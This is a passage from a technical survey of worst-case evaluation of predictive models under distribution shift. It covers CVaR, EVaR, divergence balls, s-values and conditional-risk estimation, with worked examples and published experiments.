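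They also prove that if a randomised and a deterministic classifier have the same average error rate, the CVaR of the randomised one is never higher. Because the weights are capped, the worst-case loss is at most the mean loss divided by α. It is also at most 1, and the deterministic classifier's worst-case loss always equals the smaller of these two bounds.

The comparison extends to every f-divergence ball and to any loss L between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss at each data point is replaced by the toss of a coin that comes up 1 with probability L and 0 otherwise. This gives a 0-1 loss with the same mean as L. Reweighting the data points without changing the coins' probabilities gives the same expected loss and the same divergence for the 0-1 loss as for L. An adversary facing the 0-1 loss can therefore use every shift available against L and can also reweight cases by how the coin landed,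 so the worst case for the 0-1 loss is at least as high as for L.

So among all losses between 0 and 1 with a given mean, the 0-1 loss has the highest worst case. If we divide the ten losses by 3, so that they range from 0 to 1, their mean is 0.217. At α = 0.2, their CVaR is 0.75 and their EVaR is about 0.89. For a classifier with an error rate of 21.7%, both CVaR and EVaR are 1.

The coin also shows how an evaluator could miss the benefit of randomisation. If the evaluator runs the five-model classifier once on each example and records only whether that answer was right, the losses are 0s and 1s with a mean of about 0.1, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is close to 1 again. To obtain 0.2, the evaluator has to average the loss over the five models on each example before calculating CVaR. The value near 1 is relevant only if the deployment data could favour cases in which the random choice turned out badly.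 A change in the mix of patients couldn't do this, because the classifier chooses a model at random after the patient arrives.

Zhai and colleagues built a training method on this idea and tested it on four datasets. At small α, the randomised ensembles had a much lower CVaR than a single model trained in the ordinary way. However, they report that the ensembles improved the tail by lowering accuracy on examples in the majority group. Another drawback they mention is that someone refused a credit card by a randomised model could keep reapplying until it approves the application.

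### Criterion collapse

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) places the results on f-divergence balls and CVaR in a wider class. It uses "criterion collapse" for cases in which optimising one measure also optimises another. Under the 0-1 loss, many measures collapse into the error rate, including some that don't correspond to any worst case over shifts.

Under the 0-1 loss, the Value-at-Risk (VaR) is 0 if the error rate is at most α and 1 otherwise. A classifier with the lowest error rate therefore always has the lowest VaR, but usually ties with many others. At α = 0.2, the classifier with 80% accuracy has a VaR of 0, while its CVaR and EVaR are both 1.

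Holland's main result in this part of the paper covers measures of the form

$$\inf_{\theta}\big\{\theta + \mathbb{E}_P[\rho(L-\theta)]\big\},$$

provided that some θ attains the minimum and that the measure is bounded below over the candidate models. If the function ρ never decreases, the classifiers with the lowest error rate are among the best by this measure. If ρ strictly increases, they are the only best ones. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR has this form with ρ(u) = max(0, u)/α. This ρ is flat for negative u, so the stronger conclusion doesn't follow, in keeping with the ties at saturation.

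A strictly increasing ρ gives the tilted risk, also called the entropic risk:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\gamma L}\big], \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

This measure penalizes the adversary by 1/γ for each nat of KL divergence instead of limiting the shift to a ball. Under the 0-1 loss, it stays below its maximum of 1 whenever the error rate is below 1. With γ = 5, error rates of 20% and 30% give 0.68 and 0.76, whereas EVaR at α = 0.2 is 1 for both. The penalty therefore removes the ties, but the measure still ranks classifiers by error rate.

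Holland extends the argument to Cressie–Read balls and to a class of measures from Fröhlich and Williamson, whose formula matches the dual formula for an f-divergence ball. For the latter class, he writes that the best classifiers are exactly those with the lowest error rate. This can fail when the worst case saturates at 1. If the KL radius is 1.609 and the only candidates have error rates of 25% and 30%, both have a worst case of 1, so both are optimal although only one has the lowest error rate. The infimum in the formula is not attained here, so a strictly increasing function inside it does not prevent the tie.

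Minimising a measure that doesn't always increase with the loss can produce a classifier with a high error rate. For example, the variance of a 0-1 loss is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so it is the same at 10% and 90%. Minimising it leads to a classifier that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Holland shows that minimising the variantile, an asymmetric version of the variance, also gives either the lowest or the highest error rate available.

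All these results depend on the loss taking only two values. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, and compare two classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of patients. The first misses the disease in 2% of patients and raises a false alarm for 18%, and the second makes each error on 10%. At α = 0.2 their CVaRs are 1.4 and 3.0, both below the maximum of 5 because only missed cases have that loss. CVaR reaches 5 once α falls to 0.02 for the first classifier and 0.1 for the second.

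## Is the worst case overly conservative?

Thams and colleagues write that a ball around the joint distribution of inputs and answers "may be overly conservative". For a case like their classifier with 80% accuracy, the charge amounts to the following argument:

1. The ball contains a distribution made up only of cases that the model gets wrong.
2. No plausible deployment looks like that.
3. Any ball large enough to cover the plausible shifts also contains this distribution.
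4. The worst-case loss therefore overstates the danger.

The ball contains the errors-only distribution once it reaches the saturation radius. For a KL ball, the saturation radius is 1.609 nats at an error rate of 20% and 4.6 nats at 1%, so the argument applies mainly to fairly inaccurate classifiers and strict levels. At smaller radii, the worst distribution still contains too many errors, whatever those errors have in common. The remaining steps of the argument depend on what deployments are like.

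Some of the evidence against divergence balls comes from robust training. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) tested wine-quality models under a shift from red to white wines. Training against shifts in the inputs alone lowered the loss on white wines, but methods that guard against shifts in the whole joint distribution seemed to capture the change poorly. These results don't show whether a fixed model's worst-case loss would have been far above its actual loss on white wines.

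### Can a deployment consist only of errors?

Classifier B is wrong on every case from one hospital and right everywhere else. If a developer deploys it only at that hospital, every prediction is an error. This deployment is plausible, and the cases from a single hospital are an ordinary group to consider.

Few real models fail this cleanly, but errors do cluster. Li and colleagues took a model that predicts warfarin doses and broke down its squared error by age, by race, and by both together. The error varied significantly across the combined groups in ways that the separate breakdowns did not show. They argue that such groups are hard to list in advance because each depends on a combination of attributes. A deployment that mostly serves a high-error group could have a much higher loss than the average suggests, even if the model would not be wrong on every case.

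People can also seek out a model's errors. Suppose a spam filter misses 1% of spam messages. If spammers test their messages against the filter and send only those that get through, the filter will miss all the spam it receives. For the original error rate of 1% and α = 0.2, CVaR is 0.05 and EVaR is about 0.5, so both are too low here.

Classifier A's errors are spread evenly over the hospitals, so the claim that no plausible deployment looks like the errors-only distribution is much stronger for A than for B. Without an attacker, only some unrecorded cause could concentrate A's errors in a deployment. The worst-case loss is the same for both classifiers, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

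### How large are real shifts?

Whether a ball that covers the plausible shifts also contains the errors-only distribution depends on how large those shifts are. The worst case depends only on the distribution of the loss, so the radius only has to cover the change in that distribution, which can be smaller than the change in the full data distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the data processing inequality, which implies that the divergence between two distributions of a score is never larger than the divergence between the full data distributions, and the same holds for the loss.

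For the 0-1 loss, this means a KL radius of kl(q‖p) is enough for a valid upper bound if the error rate rises from p to q. A new hospital may differ from the old ones in patient age, equipment and record-keeping, which could make the divergence between the full datasets very large. But if the error rate rises only from 20% to 25%, a radius of about 0.007 nats is still enough.

Cauchois and colleagues tested image classifiers under two real shifts. They trained the classifiers on part of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks, used the rest for validation, and then tested them on new images that other researchers had collected by following the original procedures. Each classifier gave a prediction set, a list of answers meant to contain the right one at a stated rate. The standard sets contained the right answer for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and for 80% of the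 new ImageNet images instead of 90%.

We can treat a miss as a loss of 1 and calculate the KL radius that would have been just large enough, assuming that the miss rate on the original distribution was as intended:

| Benchmark | Intended miss rate | Miss rate on new images | KL radius needed (nats) | CVaR at α = 0.2 | EVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 12% | 0.038 | 25% | 73% |
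| ImageNet | 10% | 20% | 0.044 | 50% | 86% |

EVaR at α = 0.2 uses a radius of 1.609 nats, roughly 40 times what these shifts required, and overstates the new miss rates by a factor of four to six. CVaR at the same level overstates them by a factor of two to two and a half. To match the observed miss rates, CVaR would need α ≈ 0.42 for CIFAR-10 and α = 0.5 for ImageNet. However, a ball that covers the shift can still be far from saturation.

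The figures for ordinary accuracy are similar. Cauchois and colleagues report that error rates were 50% to 100% higher on the new test sets than on the old ones. With the same increase, our classifier's error rate would rise from 20% to between 30% and 40%, which requires a radius between 0.028 and 0.105 nats. Even at the larger radius, the worst-case error rate is 40% rather than 100%.

These shifts are probably smaller than many that occur in practice, because the researchers who collected the new images were trying to reproduce the old datasets. Cauchois and colleagues also simulated shifts in nine regression datasets by reweighting the test data along the direction in which the inputs vary most. The median chi-square divergence across all datasets and shift strengths was about 0.01. At this radius, our classifier's worst-case error rate is 24%. They list divergences between 0.02 and 0.05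 for four of the datasets, but 3.65 for another, on airfoil noise. At a radius of 3.65, our classifier's worst-case error rate is 96%, and it reaches 100% at a radius of 4. (Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-square divergence both with and without a factor of ½, so their figures may differ from ours by a factor of two.) These divergences are between the full datasets, so a smaller radius may have been enough to cover the shift in the losses.

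The same radius also allows different relative increases in error for different models. A radius of 0.105 nats allows an error rate of 20% to double, but an error rate of 1% to rise about eightfold, to 8.3%. If error rates typically double after a shift, an evaluator who takes the radius from the less accurate model will be much too pessimistic about the more accurate one.

A covering ball must contain the errors-only distribution under some definitions of a plausible shift, but not all. If the evaluator believes that any fifth of the data could become the whole deployment distribution, the ball must contain it by definition, because the errors of a classifier with 80% accuracy are one such fifth. An evaluator who sets α = 0.2 adopts this belief, perhaps without intending to. The ball need not contain the errors-only distribution if the evaluator believes only that the error rate might double.

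### Setting the radius from validation data

Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating the radius from variation within the validation data. Their reasoning is that future data could plausibly shift at least as much as the validation data already vary. The main version of their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the smallest share of the data that a subset may have, such as a third.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of input features. For each direction, consider the "slabs" of data that lie between two parallel planes, and find the slab of sufficient size in which the prediction sets miss most often.
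3. Enlarge the prediction sets until they reach the intended coverage in the worst slab for most directions, for instance 95% of them.
4. Find the radius of the divergence ball that would have required the same enlargement.

We can adapt this to the error rate of a fixed model by finding the slab with the highest error rate q and setting the radius to kl(q‖p). For classifier B, suppose that the features allow a slab to isolate the hospital where it fails. The worst slab with a third of the data then contains that hospital's cases, which make up a fifth of the data, and some correctly classified cases, so its error rate is 60% and the radius is 0.38 nats. For classifier A, every slab has an error rate near 20%, so the radius is close to zero and the procedure distinguishes A from B.

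All of this information comes from the search over slabs. Under the 0-1 loss, converting 60% into a radius and taking the worst case over that ball gives 60% again. The conversion is more useful for graded losses and prediction sets, because it extends the protection to other shifts of the same divergence, including shifts in the relation between inputs and answers.

On the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the prediction sets based on an estimated radius had higher coverage than the standard ones, with all three methods that Cauchois and colleagues used to choose directions. The estimated-radius sets were not substantially larger, so a divergence ball need not be very pessimistic if its radius comes from data. However, the validation data can't reveal a kind of variation that they don't contain, and Cauchois and colleagues describe the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring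 open question.

The evaluator also has to choose the divergence. Hu and colleagues suggest basing this choice on how concentrated the shift is likely to be. At α = 0.2, a group can grow from 1% of the data to about 50% within the KL ball, but only to about 21% within the chi-square ball matched to the same subpopulation size. An evaluator who expects broad changes in the population, rather than one rare group suddenly becoming dominant, could use chi-square to reduce the pessimism without changing α.

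### Random shifts and worst-case shifts

Even a ball of the right size can give a pessimistic result, because the worst case assumes that the shift takes the most harmful direction. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested how well this assumption describes real shifts. It used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, the researchers took the full data from one and only the participants' attributes, such as age and education, from the other. From these they built an interval that should contain the second site's estimated effect 95% of the time.

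Intervals that assumed no shift contained the estimate less often than the intended 95%. Intervals based on the worst case over a KL ball reached 95%, but they were much wider than those Jin and colleagues propose, which also reached 95% in most cases. The proposed method assumes that the unobserved shift in how outcomes depend on attributes is no larger, in standardised units, than the observed shift in the attributes. Jin and colleagues set the radius of the KL ball using data that an analyst would not normally have, so the extra width can't be explained simply by a careless choice of radius.

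This is the most direct evidence that the worst case is overly conservative, but it concerns estimated effects, not the loss of a predictive model. Jin and colleagues also write the KL constraint in the opposite direction to the one in EVaR, and this reverse form can be more pessimistic about rare outcomes. Finally, the laboratories were trying to copy one another, and Jin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such settings. They exclude, for example, a change from recruiting students to recruiting middle-aged participants.

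To explain the results, they use a model in which a shift consists of many small, independent changes. The model divides the population into M equally likely pieces and multiplies the probability of each piece by an independent random factor W, before rescaling the total to 1. If M is large, the chi-square divergence of the shift is about

$$c^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathbb{E}[W]^2}.$$

The mean loss changes by a random amount whose standard deviation is at most about c × SD(L)/√M, because most of the small changes cancel out. An adversary with the same chi-square radius can raise the mean loss by c × SD(L), at least until the lowest losses have zero weight. The worst case is therefore larger than a typical random change by a factor of at least √M. (The formula in the paper has the mean of W² in place of the variance. That would imply a shift even if every factor were equal, in which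 case the distribution doesn't change.)

For example, suppose M is 1,000 and each factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The chi-square divergence is then about 0.25. If a classifier has a 20% error rate, such a random shift typically changes that rate by about 0.6 percentage points or less, whereas the worst-case shift in the ball raises it to 40%.

The comparison depends on the changes being independent. If a hospital doubles its share of the patients, all the pieces of the population from that hospital become more common together, and their effects add up instead of cancelling. For classifier B this raises the error rate to 40%, the worst case for that divergence. The random model is a reasonable objection to the worst case when the differences between two settings have many small, unrelated causes, but a weak one when a single large cause is possible.

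An uncertainty set narrower than the ball can be too small. In the same study, intervals that adjusted only for participants' recorded attributes also contained the second site's estimate too rarely, so a set that allowed only those attributes to shift would have been too small. Jin and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lu and colleagues on welfare-to-work experiments, in which changes in recorded attributes explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

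### When the worst case is too low

A KL ball can also understate the danger, because it excludes inputs that P never produces. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) consider this restriction minor in practice because their performance measure is real-valued and its distribution often has a long, continuous range.

For the 0-1 loss this defence is largely sound. Suppose a tenth of the scans in deployment come from a new scanner, and the classifier with 80% accuracy gets all of them wrong. No KL ball contains the new distribution of scans, but the overall error rate rises only to 28%, and a radius of 0.018 nats is enough to cover that error rate. The worst-case error rate can still be a valid upper bound when the inputs are new, because both possible losses, 0 and 1, already occur in the original data.

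The defence fails if new inputs produce losses larger than any under P. For the model with ten losses, no reweighting can give a mean above 3.0. But if half of the deployment data came from a new source with a loss of 10, the mean would be about 5.3, higher than CVaR or EVaR at any level. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to report the maximum loss under P as the worst possible result.

A similar problem arises when the validation sample contains no errors, because the estimated worst-case error rate is then zero over a KL ball of any radius. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 500 validation examples, but its true EVaR at α = 0.2 is about 0.45.

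### Reporting the shift that a model can tolerate

An evaluator can avoid fixing a radius by solving the reversed problem described earlier and reporting the smallest shift that would push the loss past an acceptable limit. Namkoong and colleagues call the size of this shift, measured in KL divergence, the *stability* of the system. They argue that engineers and analysts can judge an acceptable cost or error rate more easily than a plausible radius in nats. They compare this approach to the argument that made the link between smoking and lung cancer credible, that an unrecorded cause would have to be unrealistically strong to explain the link away.

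Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, express the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. Their *s*-value is the exponential of minus the smallest KL divergence that brings a statistic to zero, so values near 1 indicate that a small shift is enough. If the statistic is the mean loss minus a limit c that lies above the current mean, the formula becomes

$$s = \inf_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(L-c)}\big].$$

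This is the critical level, the α at which EVaR equals the limit. For an error rate of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5, the expectation is 0.2e^(λ/2) + 0.8e^(−λ/2). Its minimum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, at e^λ = 4, where the two terms are equal. The classifier's error rate therefore stays below the limit under any shift smaller than −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 nats.

The corresponding figure for CVaR is the smallest acceptable α, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness and write as α\*. Under the 0-1 loss, CVaR equals p/α when that ratio is below 1, so α\* is p/c, or 0.4 in this example. Every subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of the data therefore has an error rate of at most 50%.

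With the same limit of 0.5, the results for a range of classifiers are:

| Error rate | Critical α for CVaR | Critical α for EVaR | Tolerated shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Classifiers with error rates of 25%, 30% and 40% all had a worst case of 1 at α = 0.25, but here they receive different values. Without this saturation, models that meet the limit on the training distribution can be distinguished.

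Anyone acting on the result has to judge how large a shift is plausible. A tolerance of 0.22 nats is reassuring if shifts resemble those in the image benchmarks, but not if one hospital could supply all the data. Gupta and Rothenhäusler would mainly use *s*-values to rank parameters by stability, and they think any threshold should depend on the expected shift. For those who want a fixed number, they suggest from experience that a value above 0.6 indicates instability. If the limit on the error rate is 0.5, this rule would flag every classifier with an error rate above 10%. The threshold corresponds to a shift of 0.51 nats, more than ten times the radius that either image benchmark required.

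They also acknowledge that an *s*-value for shifts of every kind "might be very conservative". Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that produce the same regression line. For one of them, a shift of 0.77 nats in the whole distribution (*s* = 0.465) is enough to reduce the slope to zero, but no shift in the predictor alone can. For another, the *s*-value is 0.63 for both kinds of shift. How conservative the worst case is therefore depends on the data as well as on the measure.

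For graded losses, the ranking of two models can depend on the limit. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.7 on half the data and 1.2 on the other half. With a limit of 1.0, it tolerates a shift of 0.02 nats, while the first model, with ten losses, tolerates about 0.065. With a limit of 2.0, the second model tolerates any reweighting, while the first tolerates 0.745 nats. An evaluator should therefore choose the limit before comparing the models.

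A high limit also makes estimation harder. For exponentially distributed losses, Namkoong and colleagues' results imply that the error in the estimated stability shrinks at the same rate as that of an ordinary mean, apart from logarithmic factors, if the limit is at most twice the mean loss. If the limit is four times the mean, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They prove that no estimator can avoid this slowdown across distributions with tails of this type. If the rate at which the tail falls is also unknown, the error may shrink only like 1/ln n.

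Under the 0-1 loss, every value in the table still depends only on the error rate, so classifiers A and B have the same tolerance. Namkoong and colleagues show why this matters with two models that predict whether people use healthcare services. The models had almost the same accuracy on new data from 2015, the year of their training data, but their accuracies diverged sharply in later years. Stability calculated from right and wrong answers on the 2015 data would have been almost the same for both. They instead suggest applying the measure to the expected prediction error given a set of variables that may change over time or between places.

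## Letting only chosen attributes shift

Classifiers A and B get the same worst-case loss because the adversary may weight right and wrong answers differently, even on examples whose recorded attributes are identical. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing some attributes Z, such as age or hospital, and letting only their distribution change. The distribution of everything else given Z stays the same as in training. If Z is the hospital and one hospital's examples become twice as common, the right and wrong answers there both become twice as common.

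### CVaR of the conditional risk

The weights now depend only on Z. Among cases with the same Z the losses keep their proportions, so only their average matters. This average is the conditional risk:

$$\mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}_P[L \mid Z], \qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w(Z)\,L] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(Z)\,\mu(Z)].$$

If no weight may exceed 1/α, the adversary solves the same problem as before with μ(Z) in place of L. The worst case is therefore the CVaR of the conditional risk, which Li and colleagues estimate. It equals the highest mean loss on any subpopulation that is defined by Z alone and makes up at least an α-fraction of the data.

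The worst-case mean loss when only Z shifts can never exceed CVaR of the loss, because every weight function of Z that respects the cap is also allowed in the original problem. The bound also follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, since Jensen's inequality implies that (μ(Z) − η)₊ is at most the average of (L − η)₊ given Z, for every η. Adding an attribute to Z allows more weight functions, so it can raise the worst case but not lower it. The same reasoning applies to a KL or chi-square ball whose weights depend only on Z.

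If Z is empty, the worst case is the mean loss. If Z contains all the inputs and the label, Z determines the loss of a deterministic model, so μ(Z) equals L and the worst case is the CVaR of the loss.

Suppose that a classifier with a 20% error rate serves three age groups. They make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and their error rates are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. With Z as the age group, the results are:

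| Level α | CVaR of the loss | CVaR of the conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The worst fifth of the data is the 20% group, whose average loss is 0.45. The worst half also includes the 30% group, whose average loss is 0.20, so the value at α = 0.5 is (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.20)/0.5 = 0.30. Below α = 0.2 the value stays at 0.45, so the measure still saturates, but at the highest conditional risk instead of the highest loss. EVaR at α = 0.5 falls from 0.75 to 0.37 when its weights may depend only on the age group. With the hospital as Z, classifier A scores 0.2 at every α, while classifier B scores 0.4 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 0.2.

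For graded losses, the conditional risk also averages out label noise. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong illustrate this in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* with a regression problem that has one input X and absolute error as the loss. In 15% of the data, X is negative and the label is exactly −X. In the rest, X is positive and the label is X plus standard normal noise. A model that predicts X everywhere has a mean loss of 1.0 on the minority, and at α = 0.15 the CVaR of its conditional risk given X is about 1.16. The CVaR of its loss at the same α is about 1.89, and three quarters of the cases in that tail are majority cases with large noise.

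### Estimating the conditional risk

The evaluator observes one loss for each case, not the average loss over all cases with the same Z. If Z has a few common values, averaging the observed losses within each group is enough to estimate that average. But if Z includes age in days, genetic markers and a medical history, every patient may have a different value.

One remedy is to collect several labels for each input, for instance from different annotators. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong prove that with m labels for each of n inputs and a bounded loss, the error of their estimate for a fixed model is of order 1/√m or 1/√n, whichever is larger, divided by α. With only one label per input, their estimate is the CVaR of the observed losses. Extra labels are often impossible to get, though, such as when the label is a patient's one outcome.

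Li and colleagues instead predict the loss from Z and then estimate the tail of the predictions:

1. Divide the validation data into K parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a regression model μ̂ to predict the loss from Z, with squared error as the criterion. Also find the threshold q̂ that separates the highest α-fraction of the predictions from the rest.
3. On the part set aside, calculate the CVaR of the predictions μ̂(Z) with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Then add the average of the correction below.
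4. Repeat this for each part and average the K results.

The correction for a case with attributes Z and loss L is

$$\hat\tau(Z)\,\big(L-\hat\mu(Z)\big), \qquad \hat\tau(Z) = \begin{cases} 1/\alpha & \text{if } \hat\mu(Z)\ge\hat q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any regression method can be used, including a deep network. Keeping the two sets of data separate matters because a flexible regression could fit the noise in its own training losses, and the result would then move back towards the CVaR of the loss.

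The correction compares predicted and actual losses on the cases that the regression identifies as worst. Suppose the regression correctly identifies the worst fifth of the data in the three-group example but predicts an error rate of 0.40 there instead of 0.45. The uncorrected estimate at α = 0.2 is then 0.40. The average correction is 5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05, which raises the estimate to the correct value of 0.45.

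In a large sample without ties, the corrected estimate is the true mean loss of the selected cases. These make up an α-fraction of the data, so their mean loss can't exceed the worst case, and selection errors make the estimate too low. A fairly accurate regression misplaces only cases whose conditional risk is close to the threshold. Few cases lie there, and swapping them barely changes the mean. The corrected estimate's error is therefore second order in the regression error, while the uncorrected estimate's error is first order.

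Under the main theorem, the corrected estimate is normally distributed around the true value, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, which yields ordinary confidence intervals. The theorem requires the regression error to shrink faster than n^(−1/3) at every value of Z, and the conditional risk to have a positive density at the threshold. With two continuous attributes, if the conditional risk is known only to have a bounded slope, the best possible rate for the regression error is about n^(−1/4). This is too slow, so the theorem then needs a conditional risk that is smoother or has a simpler structure.

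Li and colleagues also bound the error in finite samples when the loss is bounded. One bound grows with the complexity of the class of regression models, which makes it useless for deep networks. Another depends on how well the regression predicts new losses and not on the number of attributes, but one of its terms shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Both include 2/α times the distance between the true conditional risk and the closest function that the regression class can represent. The evaluator can't observe this distance, and at α = 0.05 it is multiplied by 40, so a regression that can't represent an important combination of attributes may make the estimated worst case far too low without the evaluator noticing.

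### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues used the records of 4,788 patients to compare four models that predict the square root of the right warfarin dose: linear regression, ridge regression, XGBoost and random forests. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had found that a linear model did better on average than several more complicated ones, and Li and colleagues asked whether it was also as good for small groups. They took Z to be all the inputs, including genetic markers and medical history, which is the strictest choice that excludes the dose itself.

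The linear model's worst case stayed close to those of the other three at every level down to α = 0.05. This supports choosing the simplest model, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. At α = 0.05, the worst-case squared error was up to six times the average for all four models.

Their other experiment tested whether the measure can predict which model will do best on later data. The task was to classify satellite images from the Functional Map of the World dataset into 62 land-use categories. They compared three networks pretrained on ImageNet with a version of CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. They chose the version so that its validation accuracy was similar to theirs. The validation set had 11,483 images from 2003 to 2013, and the test set had 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The loss was cross-entropy, and Z contained the image's metadata, such as location,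 region and cloud cover.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa | Later loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

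DenseNet IRM had the lowest average validation loss, but CLIP had a clearly lower estimated worst-case loss than the other three models, and its lead grew as α fell. CLIP also had the lowest loss and the highest accuracy on the later images, both overall and in Africa, the region where every model was least accurate. When Li and colleagues added the true category to Z, the worst-case losses became much higher for all four models, because the adversary could then also make difficult categories more common.

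The result is good evidence that the measure can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in averages, but it comes from four models and one change over time. The comparison tests the models' ranking but not whether the worst-case loss matched the later loss. The choice of loss also contributes to CLIP's lead. In Africa, CLIP's accuracy is only five percentage points higher than DenseNet ERM's, but its cross-entropy is 2.33 lower, which suggests that the DenseNet model was much more confident in its wrong answers.

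### Training against the same shifts

The work of Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong is the training counterpart of this evaluation. They let only the distribution of the inputs shift, so Z = X, and look for the model with the lowest CVaR of the conditional risk. A new regression for every candidate model would be impractical, so they use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big] = \sup_{0\le h\le 1}\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(X)(L-\eta)\big].$$

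The best h is 1 where the conditional risk is above η and 0 elsewhere. In a finite sample where every input is unique, h could instead be 1 for exactly the cases with a loss above η, which would again give CVaR of the loss. Restricting h to functions that change gradually with the inputs prevents this. A patient with a large loss then counts for little if similar patients have small losses.

The method's drawbacks are that it relies on an assumption about how quickly the conditional risk can change and that it converges slowly. In the preferred version, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) with d input features, so with ten features, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Evaluators mostly want an upper bound on the worst case, and for that purpose the estimate converges at the faster rate n^(−1/4), whatever the number of features. The method also did better in simulations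 than the general rate suggests. With 50 features and more than 1,000 examples, its models had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than models trained on the average loss or with the method's joint-distribution counterpart.

They also consider an unrecorded variable C, such as income, that affects the outcome and varies between groups. Suppose that knowing C would change the conditional risk by at most δ. For a fixed model, a short calculation shows that the worst case over subpopulations defined by both Z and C is then at most

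$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(Z)) + \delta.$$

If unrecorded variables could change the error rate within any of the three age groups by up to 0.10, the error rate on the worst fifth is at most 0.55. The evaluator still has to justify δ without having observed C.

Hu and colleagues take a more structured approach after showing that an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rates. The user sorts the data into categories, and only the shares of the categories may shift, within an f-divergence ball. For a chi-square ball of moderate radius r, the worst case is exactly

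$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] + \sqrt{r}\;\mathrm{SD}_P(\mu(Z)).$$

The earlier formula used the standard deviation of the loss here. In the three-group example, the standard deviation is 0.40 for the loss and 0.13 for the conditional risk. At r = 0.25, the worst case therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.27.

The categories can be class labels, subtypes within a class, or the times and places of data collection. Hu and colleagues reason that data collected in the same situation are likely to "share the same destiny" in a future shift. They let the user choose the categories rather than inferring them from the data.

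With this restriction, the worst case no longer has to agree with the error rate. In the experiments described earlier, Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers against shifts in class proportions, with the same KL radius of 0.5. The table compares these classifiers with ordinary ones on three datasets and adds the worst case over the full KL ball, which we calculated from the error rates.

| Dataset | Training | Error rate | Worst case, any shift | Worst case, class shares |
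|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Ordinary | 22.4% | 69% | 62.3% |
| Blood | Class-robust | 33.4% | 82% | 36.7% |
| Adult | Ordinary | 15.3% | 59% | 30.4% |
| Adult | Class-robust | 18.7% | 64% | 19.1% |
| Satimage | Ordinary | 25.2% | 73% | 39.5% |
| Satimage | Class-robust | 32.2% | 81% | 39.6% |

On Blood and Adult, the less accurate classifier is much safer if the class shares change, but evaluating over the full KL ball gives the opposite ranking. On Satimage, class-robust training raised the error rate without any benefit.

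Retraining may not help a weak group, even after an evaluation has found it. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested robust training, balanced sampling and separate models for each group in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They used five hospital prediction tasks, with groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, none of the methods did better than ordinary training on all the data, for the worst group or any other. They conclude that improvement may require more data or less noisy prediction problems.

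A high conditional risk does not necessarily mean that the model is poor. Their hospital mortality model mostly had higher losses on groups with higher death rates. In their largest database, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, against 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have a cross-entropy of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. The worst subpopulation can therefore be the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so an evaluator should compare the model's loss on it with a reasonable alternative's loss on the same patients.

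### Holding other attributes fixed

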